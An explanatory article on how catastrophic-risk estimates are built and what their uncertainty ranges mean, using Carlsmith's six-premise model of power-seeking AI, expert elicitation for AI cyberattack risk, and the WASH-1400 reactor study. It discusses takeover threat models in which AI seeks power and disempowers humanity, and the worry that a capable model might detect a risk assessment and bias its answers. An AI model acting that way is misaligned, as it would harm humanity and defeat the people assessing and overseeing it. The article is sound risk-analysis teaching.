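# Uncertainty Ranges and Sensitivity Analysis in Estimates of Catastrophic Risk

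## Multiplying conditional probabilities into one risk figure

An estimate of catastrophic risk gives a probability for an event such as a reactor disaster, the escape of a deadly pathogen from a laboratory, or the permanent loss of human control over artificial intelligence. Published estimates often include an uncertainty range, which gives a low and a high figure around the central one. Some also include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when the inputs and assumptions change. To interpret either, readers need to know how the central figure was calculated.

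Insurers can estimate the risk of common hazards, such as house fires, by counting past cases. Some kinds of catastrophe have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Analysts usually split such a catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability for each step and multiply the probabilities.

Reactor engineers tried this early. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that in 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the plutonium works that General Electric ran for the US government, proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events" made up of small malfunctions and mistakes. Engineers would examine each event separately and combine the results. Eight months later General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data fitted the statistical method badly,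 and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects. WASH-740, a 1957 government report on civilian plants, gave alarming estimates of the consequences of a worst-case accident but had no method for estimating its likelihood. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first full-scope study of both the likelihood and consequences of accidents.

There is even less evidence about newer dangers. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and the figure that insiders call p(doom) is a best guess. But a guess can also be broken into parts that other people can then dispute.

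### The chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same step, repeated for a longer sequence, gives the chain rule:

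P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps in a sequence gives the exact probability of the whole sequence, because when each factor is written as a fraction, its numerator cancels the denominator of the next. The steps need not be independent, but each factor must be conditional on all the steps before it, and calculations go wrong when this requirement is not met.

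Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each of which fails on one demand in 100. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 gives one double failure in 10,000 demands. But the pumps are in the same basement, and a flood that stops one tends to stop the other, so the second pump fails one time in five when the first has failed. The correct product is 1/100 × 1/5, or one in 500. The first answer was too low by a factor of 20 because it used the second pump's overall probability of failure instead of its conditional probability of failure given that the first had failed.

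An estimate with this structure is a multiplicative risk model, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The chain rule guarantees only that the multiplication is valid. If someone misjudges the factors, the error carries over into the product. The product also excludes catastrophes that occur through other sequences of steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

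Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a much-discussed model of this kind for AI while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy; make and carry out plans; and model the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

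The table lists his six premises about the period up to 2070, with the probability he assigned to each, assuming the ones above it are true. The running product is the probability that all the premises down to that row are true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
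| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
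| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He gives a short argument for each factor. He bases the 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress. He gives the second a 20% chance of being false because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work that seems to require planning agents. On the third, he expects full alignment (an AI system whose objectives never lead it to seek power unintentionally) to be very difficult, but the premise concerns a less demanding goal. It is about how hard it is to build a system that behaves acceptably in the circumstances it will actually meet, compared with one that only looks as if it will, and he finds that much harder to judge.

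The fourth factor shows the effect of conditioning. Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, supposing that people can build such systems, have strong reasons to, and find the dangerous versions much easier to make than the safe ones. Without those suppositions, he would give it a fairly low probability today; the product of the first four factors is 13.5% by this route. He leaves the other 35% because people might respond to early warnings, the systems' abilities might be limited, and everybody has strong incentives to avoid mistakes of that size. For the fifth premise, he points to the very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. He admits that he has not thought very much about the sixth.

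Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of the other 95%, the probability that the catastrophe does not happen. At his figures, 35 percentage points come from worlds in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070, 13 from worlds without strong incentives to build them, and 31 from worlds in which safe versions are not much harder to build. The remaining 16 or so come from worlds in which one of the last three premises fails. Most of the 95% therefore comes from the technology arriving late or the alignment problem proving manageable, and relatively little from people recovering after things have gone badly wrong.

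The appendix also has a version with three premises, given probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. An argument that requires less should be at least as probable as one that requires more, but the shorter version gives 4.6% and the longer one 5.1%. The difference is trivial, and Carlsmith regards small differences as noise, but it gives some idea of how precisely a person can set such numbers. He wants readers to hold them "very lightly" and discusses several biases that affect many-step arguments. He also found that the product ranged from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end ones.

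He describes estimates based on these premises as lower bounds, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios like that.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%. The note gives a new total but no new factors, so readers cannot tell which premises he had come to think more likely. Many different changes would double the product, such as raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each. Carlsmith later cut the text to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The shorter version keeps the six premises and the 2070 date, as can be seen from Thorstad's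 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates them in order to attack them.

Thorstad disputes the idea that agents of many kinds will pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. He observes that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the argument, one would have to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it. This objection applies mainly to the model's third and fourth premises. A reader persuaded to halve the probabilities of both would get a total risk of 1.3%.

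Thorstad restates the premises without their conditions. This does no harm when he examines them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities in this form would give the wrong risk figure. The unconditional probability of full disempowerment already includes the chance that people build the systems, deploy them and lose control of them, so multiplying it by the probabilities of the earlier premises would count those steps twice.

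Other readers have used the breakdown as Carlsmith hoped, to locate disagreements that the totals alone would not show. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided that he had set the fourth premise too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed most of the remaining difference to his greater optimism about remedies, and thought it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Nate Soares, whose reply the same newsletter summarises, expects advanced AI significantly sooner, so he disagrees with Carlsmith on the first premise. Shah's 4% is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both worked through the same six steps.

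### Terms for an uncertain number

Carlsmith's percentages are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, expressed as probabilities. Someone who would pay up to 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of about 30% in rain. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and Carlsmith's 5% is odds of 1 to 19.

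Analysts often have no single number in mind for an input and instead use a distribution, which is a spread of possible values with a weight on each. Suppose five specialists put the chance that a valve sticks at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, and an analyst weights them equally. The median, the value with half the weight on either side, is 3%. The mean, the sum divided by the count, is 10%, because the 40% answer pulls it up. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the weight lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. The range from the 5th percentile to the 95th is the 90% interval. If 5% of a distribution lies below 10 and 95% lies below 150, its 90% interval is 10 to 150.

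Engineers who estimate rare failures are commonly uncertain by a factor, not by a fixed amount. They may think a rate could be three times higher or three times lower than their middle guess. The lognormal distribution suits this situation. It is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar symmetrical bell curve. On an ordinary scale it has a long tail to the right and never falls below zero. (It has no upper limit either, so for probabilities it is safe only when they are well below 1.)

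Its spread is usually given as an error factor, the number by which one multiplies and divides the median to get the ends of the 90% interval. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper, work through a component with a median of 50 failures per million hours and an error factor of 3. Dividing and multiplying by 3 gives a 90% interval of 16.7 to 150. The mean comes out at 62.5, above the median, because of the long right tail. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the formulas are:

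median = e^μ  
mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)  
error factor = e^(1.645σ)

An error factor of 3 therefore corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, and makes the mean 1.25 times the median.

A distribution for a failure rate describes lack of knowledge, which differs from chance variation. If engineers do not know whether a pump fails 20 or 100 times per million hours, more testing would reduce their uncertainty. Even if they knew the rate was exactly 50, chance variation would prevent them from knowing whether the pump will fail next Tuesday. A credence about a single future event usually reflects both.

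Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as whether Carlsmith's third factor should be 40% or 60%. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps, links and routes to catastrophe. Two examples are the builder who acts from curiosity without any strong incentive and General Electric's trouble imagining every path to failure. Changing the 40% to 60% would not account for a path missing from the model.

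### Two meanings of "conservative"

In safety engineering, a conservative estimate overstates the danger. In the late 1940s, an advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that the empty land around a reactor should extend for a distance in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford therefore needed five miles. Bartel reports that a veteran of the Atomic Energy Commission later thought the formula "very conservative and, for reactors now operating, very unrealistic". The committee defended it on the grounds that it knew too little to recommend that people live any closer. Britton and colleagues use "conservative" in the same sense. They think risk analysis should aim for the best estimate but err towards caution in questionable cases.

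Advocates of action against a danger often call an estimate conservative when they believe it is too low. A campaigner might argue, for example, that "even on a conservative estimate" a risk is one in a thousand, and that this already justifies spending money on it. Carlsmith's lower bounds also err on the low side, although he does not call them conservative.

In both uses of "conservative", the speaker makes assumptions that count against the conclusion he or she hopes to reach. A regulator who wants to declare a plant safe assumes the worst and checks whether it still passes, while an advocate who wants to show that a risk is serious assumes the best and checks whether the risk is still worth worrying about. If one of them quotes the other's figure as "a conservative 1%", it could mean at most 1% or at least 1%. From here on, we use "conservative" for estimates that err towards overstating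 the danger, and we note where a source uses the word the other way.

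## Input ranges taken from expert judgement

Carlsmith set all six of his percentages himself. In larger projects, analysts ask each of a group of specialists for a range as well as a best guess. Risk analysts call this expert elicitation when it follows a fixed procedure. They use a procedure because people answering without one tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and because two specialists can read the same question differently without noticing.

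A recent example comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a way to estimate how much large language models would help criminals carry out cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They calculate the probability of success with a multiplicative risk model of the steps in an attack. Few of these quantities have good data, so experts have to estimate much of the rest.

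### From a question to a range

Before asking experts for a number, the modellers have to decide exactly what it measures. They might ask for the probability that a hostile government's hackers get into a company's network at all, which a specialist can estimate from a general sense of how often such attackers succeed. Or they might split the step into smaller ones that are easier to think about, such as guessing a password or tricking an employee. But a list of smaller steps leaves out any route that nobody thought of. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the separate parts, in which case the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues split a step until a specialist can estimate it, and avoid splitting it when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how.

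They first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past frequencies and incident reports. For attackers with AI, they choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They then ask what the quantity would be if a given task were the hardest that the attacker's language model could solve more than nine times out of ten. The question is precise but hard to answer, because the expert must infer a system's general usefulness to criminals from one test problem.

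The experts then follow the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Working alone, each gives written reasons and answers four questions about every quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is the best guess?
4. How confident is the expert, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the low and high figures?

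The questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to build a narrow range around it, so the best guess comes third. The last question lets experts say how sure they are of their own range, instead of requiring a 90% interval, which many people find hard to picture.

The analysts then have to put the answers on a common scale. Suppose an expert expects between 20 and 80 attacks a year and is 70% confident in that range. If the expert's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, 20 and 80 are the 15th and 85th percentiles, and the median is 40. The 90% interval is wider, from about 13 to 120, which is an error factor of 3. Murray and colleagues instead fit curves with fixed upper and lower limits, but use the stated confidence in the same way.

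These ranges describe uncertainty about an average. An expert might think the average ransom payment is between $100,000 and $300,000 while knowing that a few victims pay millions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably underestimate total risk where rare, extreme cases cause much of the damage, and they would model those cases separately.

After the first round, the organisers collect the answers and identify the largest disagreements for the group to discuss. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, question the experts' reasoning. Everybody then gives a second set of answers, but nobody has to agree with the group or change a number. The discussion can reveal that someone misread a question or knew a fact that the others didn't. It also makes the second-round answers no longer independent, so any convergence is weaker evidence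 of accuracy than it might seem.

Pooling the final answers involves another choice. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a step between 1% and 3%, and another puts it between 20% and 40%. Averaging the limits gives a range of 10.5% to 21.5%, which neither of them believes. Murray and colleagues keep the disagreement. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values at random many times, and for each draw they pick one expert and use that person's answers throughout. If Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the quantity is no greater than x, the pooled distribution for n experts is:

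F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

In the example, about half the draws would fall in the low range and half in the high one. Using one expert's answers for a whole draw also preserves the links between them. An expert who thinks that companies defend themselves badly will give high probabilities for several steps, and picking a different expert for each step would lose that link.

### A test with altered numbers

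Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert a model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company and asked him to check twelve probabilities. They had altered three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons given for them to match. They warned him that some values might be false but didn't tell him which.

| Step | Original low, best and high values | Altered values | The expert's reaction |
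|---|---|---|---|
| Running hostile code on the victim's machines | 20%, 50%, 90% | 60%, 85%, 95% | Probably a little high; perhaps 40%, 60%, 80% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 25%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 90%, 98% | A little high too |
| Collecting data to use for extortion | 75%, 90%, 95% | 10%, 25%, 40% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time in the direction of the original, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cybersecurity. The test was small, with one reviewer who knew he was looking for errors. His objections were also mild. The best value for running hostile code had risen from 50% to 85%, and he thought it "probably a little high". A reviewer who had not been warned might have let it pass. His own suggested range for that step was 40 percentage points wide, compared with 70 in the original.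 In both versions, the written reasons for all three steps included a warning that the source material was weak.

### Too few experts

Experts can take up to a month of part-time work to complete one model, which can contain tens of quantities, each with five levels of AI capability. To save effort, Murray and colleagues do not ask how much AI would raise a success probability that is already above 85%.

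Suitable experts are also hard to find. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require both deep knowledge of the danger, such as how people make biological weapons, and a good understanding of AI development. Very few people have both, and even they struggle to give informed answers without earlier incidents or test results to start from.

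Generalist forecasters with good records are one substitute for specialists. The participants noted that such forecasters can compete with specialists on some kinds of question, but did not settle whether they could do so on something as technical as how much a particular AI ability helps at one step of a cyberattack.

Another substitute is a language model. Murray and colleagues had one write detailed profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, including the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. A model then answered the questions as each expert, and the researchers averaged the results. Its instructions included the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts on trends and reasoning. When the researchers made the same estimate from two different benchmarks that test similar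 skills, the answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This suggests the method is consistent, but a badly biased method could be consistent too. The agreement with only one of the human groups is hard to interpret because nobody knows which group was right.

Jackson and colleagues also discuss the problem of circularity. The systems producing the estimate would have the same basic design as the systems whose danger is in question. Any blind spot they share would carry over into the estimate, and a more capable system that detected a risk assessment might bias its answers. A model's answers also depend heavily on its training data. Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models favour familiar situations and give differing answers. Because few human experts are available, Jackson and colleagues would still not rule the method out, but they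 want people to supervise and test it. They also expect policymakers to trust it less than a panel of human experts, even where it forecasts as well.

### Checking ranges against known answers

Researchers can test whether people's ranges are too narrow by asking them questions with known answers. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of their 90% intervals will contain the true value. Most people do much worse. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. The truth fell outside those ranges about 43% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. After seeing their results and trying again, the students still missed about a fifth of the answers. Later researchers have often found that 90% intervals contain the truth only about half the time.

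Those students were answering general-knowledge questions, and specialists may do better in their own fields. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to find out which specialists do. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for a set of seed questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers. The percentiles divide the possible values into four bands. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

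If pᵢ stands for these expected shares and sᵢ for the shares that actually occur over N questions, the mismatch is:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. He multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a large weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain everything. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

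With 20 seed questions, the expected numbers in the four bands are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Ana's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so 16 of her 20 intervals contain the truth. Her calibration score is about 0.62. Ben's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so only 10 of his intervals contain the truth, and his score is about 0.00014. Unless Ben's ranges are far more informative, Ana's weight will be thousands of times larger, and the pooled answer will be almost entirely hers. Equal weighting, as Murray and colleagues use it, would give Ben half the weight despite his record of badly overconfident ranges. But Cooke's method can make a whole panel's estimate depend on one or two people, chosen by their performance on a short quiz.

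The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. This is plausible if the real questions concern corrosion rates in a new alloy and the seed questions concern corrosion rates in known alloys. For a catastrophe that has never happened, no seed question closely resembles the real ones. Analysts can check a model of flood damage against flood records, but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, they cannot check a model of an unprecedented disaster against outcomes until the disaster happens, and the model is meant to help prevent it. They can sometimes check part of such a model. For example, an experiment can measure how much better novice hackers perform with an AI system than without one, and modellers can compare the result with what the experts predicted for that step.

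We would learn little about the quality of a single probability even if we waited to see whether the event happened. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, the outcome favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 99 to 95. We would need a long series of comparable forecasts to distinguish between them, which nobody can collect for human extinction.

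### Very small probabilities

The format of the answer also matters. Murray and colleagues told their language model to give each probability to two decimal places, such as 0.45. This is precise enough for the steps of a ransomware attack, many of which succeed more often than not. For a question about human extinction, the smallest possible answer above zero in this format would be one in a hundred.

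People who answer in percentages face a weaker version of the same restriction. They can write 0.0001%, but few do, and 1% feels like a very small number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent, while those who answered as "1 in X", with some rare events listed for comparison, typically gave less than one in a million. The list may have pulled their answers down, so the lower figure is not necessarily their true opinion. But the change of form moved the typical answer by a factor of 10,000 or more, so it is doubtful that most of these people had a definite opinion.

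Experienced forecasters and specialists are probably less easily swayed, but they disagree with each other. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers, estimated the probabilities of disasters over the rest of the century. They worked alone at first and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

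A modeller who took this input from the specialists would therefore get a result about eight times higher than one who took it from the superforecasters. There are reasons to doubt both panels. People who believe a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, while superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions and found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Both had underestimated the speed of AI progress. The typical forecast in each group put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 10%, and this happened in July of that year. The result is a reason to distrust either group when it expects slow AI progress, but it is only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction.

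### The reactor study's error bounds

Nuclear engineers argued publicly and at length in the 1970s about ranges of this kind in WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They used event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its causes. They used records of how often pumps and valves failed where they had them, and relied on engineers' judgement elsewhere.

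The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors expected to be running in the United States by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. According to the study, most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The executive summary gave an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction on the probabilities, and a factor of 4 on the numbers of deaths. With a factor of 5, the chance of a core melt ranges from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor per year.

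The Commission's press release praised the study as "an objective and meaningful estimate". Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, particularly about the executive summary, and in 1977 the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the general method and recommended that the Commission use it more, but they were much less happy with the numbers.

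Lewis and colleagues did not object to the use of judgement itself. They pointed out that the final odds at a racecourse are only the opinions of handicappers and gamblers, yet agree remarkably well with the results in the long run. The study's engineers had mostly judged the kinds of steps they knew from experience, and nobody had simply guessed the overall probability of a melt. Lewis and colleagues worried more about events that nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of the steel vessel around the core. Engineers have no record of burst reactor vessels comparable to the thousands of race results a gambler sees.

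Their harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod had a measured failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. For a lower bound, the analysts assumed that the rods failed independently:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

For an upper bound, they assumed that in 1% of cases in which one rod failed, all of them did:

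10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

They then assumed a lognormal distribution with its centre midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. This amounts to taking the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

If the study had used a normal distribution, the centre would have been the ordinary average of the bounds, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the centre it used. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to suppose that the truth lay midway between the two bounds. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred a later analysis by the Commission's staff, who knew of one test in which the emergency shutdown system of a German reactor had failed. From one such failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the staff estimated a failure probability four or five times higher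 than the study's.

Some other errors lowered the risk estimate and others raised it. The study probably allowed too little for common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables several systems at once, and Lewis and colleagues doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But it also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and it often used the pessimistic assumptions customary in regulation. It examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Some of those lacked an automatic pump shut-off that cut the calculated chance of one kind of melt by a factor of ten in one of the two reactors studied.

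Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether these errors made the overall figure too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Each doubtful assumption, whether it raised or lowered the estimate, added uncertainty that the analysts should have carried through to the final range, and in several places they had not. The review group did not have time to calculate a better range, but it judged a factor of 5 to be too small.

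In January 1979 the Commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting the findings (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out copies of the study only with the review attached. The staff could still use the methods to compare one accident sequence or design with another, where there were enough data.

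Ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. After a routine disturbance shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified human error, small losses of coolant and disturbances of this type as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

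The accident supports the study's account of how things go wrong more strongly than it contradicts the study's numbers. At the central estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years the Commission's staff had counted is about 3%. At the top of the study's range, one per 4,000, the chance is about 15%. One early accident is therefore surprising under the central estimate but doesn't refute the range.

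In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. By then the world's light-water reactors, the type the study covered, had run for something over 10,000 reactor-years (this excludes Chernobyl, which had a different design). Four of their cores had melted, three at Fukushima and one at Three Mile Island. That is roughly one for every 2,500 to 3,000 reactor-years, which is above the top of the study's range. But the three at Fukushima had a single cause, and counting accidents instead of cores gives roughly one for every 5,000 to 6,000 reactor-years, which is within the range. Both rates are several times the central estimate, although the study was about American plants. The United States has had one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.25 implied by the central estimate, and its plants have changed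 considerably since Three Mile Island.

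## Input bounds taken from records without a catastrophe

Analysts can estimate some inputs from past failures, such as the few reactor core meltdowns or smaller accidents in laboratories. Many other dangers have no recorded failures, but analysts can still use a long record without a catastrophe to set an upper limit on an input. If the risk were high, a catastrophe would probably have happened by now.

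### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which the chance of an empty record is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

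By the rule of three, if n trials pass without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n at a threshold of 5%. For 100 trials this gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. A stricter threshold changes only the numerator, which becomes 4.6 for a threshold of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million.

Before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had counted 659 reactor-years without a core melt. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/659, or about one melt in 220 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one in 20,000. Supporting a figure that low from the record alone would have required 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

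The result is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. If 1,000 cars cross a bridge without a collapse, the bound is three collapses per 1,000 cars, but nobody would expect three collapses in the next 1,000 crossings. A bridge strong enough to carry trains would have the same bound, because the formula uses only the number of trials. The bound means that if p were above 3/n, a record without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, which is different from saying that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

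Assigning probabilities to values of p requires a prior, a distribution describing what one believed about p before seeing the record. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior weight on each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n trials without the event if p has that value. The table shows the results for four priors after 1,000 trials without the event.

| Prior belief about p | Mean after 1,000 empty trials | 95th percentile |
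|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 335 |
| Equal weight on each factor of ten from one in a million to 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Equal weight on each factor of ten from one in a trillion to 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 99% certain that the event is impossible, otherwise as in the first row | 1 in 100 million | 0 |

The means differ by a factor of 100,000, although the trials are the same. Only the first prior gives a 95th percentile close to 3/n, so anyone who treats the rule of three as a statement of probability is in effect adopting that prior. It is an odd prior for a catastrophe, because it gives the range from 50% to 51% the same weight as the whole range below 1%.

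### How long humans have survived

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to our species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Humanity's survival is evidence about all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up separate estimates of the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards could miss some.

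They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so that the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). This is also the likelihood of μ, meaning the probability that a given rate assigns to the record we have. They compared the likelihood of each rate with that of a very low one, 10⁻⁸ per year, under which humans would almost certainly have survived until now. They then found the rates at which the relative likelihood fell to one in ten and to one in a million. For 200,000 years of survival, the sums are:

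2.3 / 200,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 87,000 per year  
13.8 / 200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 14,000 per year

The 5% threshold of the rule of three would give one in 67,000. The bound tightens if one counts a longer record.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual bound at a likelihood of one in ten | Annual bound at a likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
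| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Using the longer records requires the stronger assumption that the risks to early *Homo* were at least as high as the natural risks to us. If the rate varied over the period, the bound applies to its average.

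Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against other species. The highest typical rate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the median human-like species in the fossil record lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. Both imply extinction rates well below the bound of one in 14,000 a year. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres come close to the bound, at about one every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but people in southern Africa seem to have done well before and after the largest recent one, 74,000 years ago.

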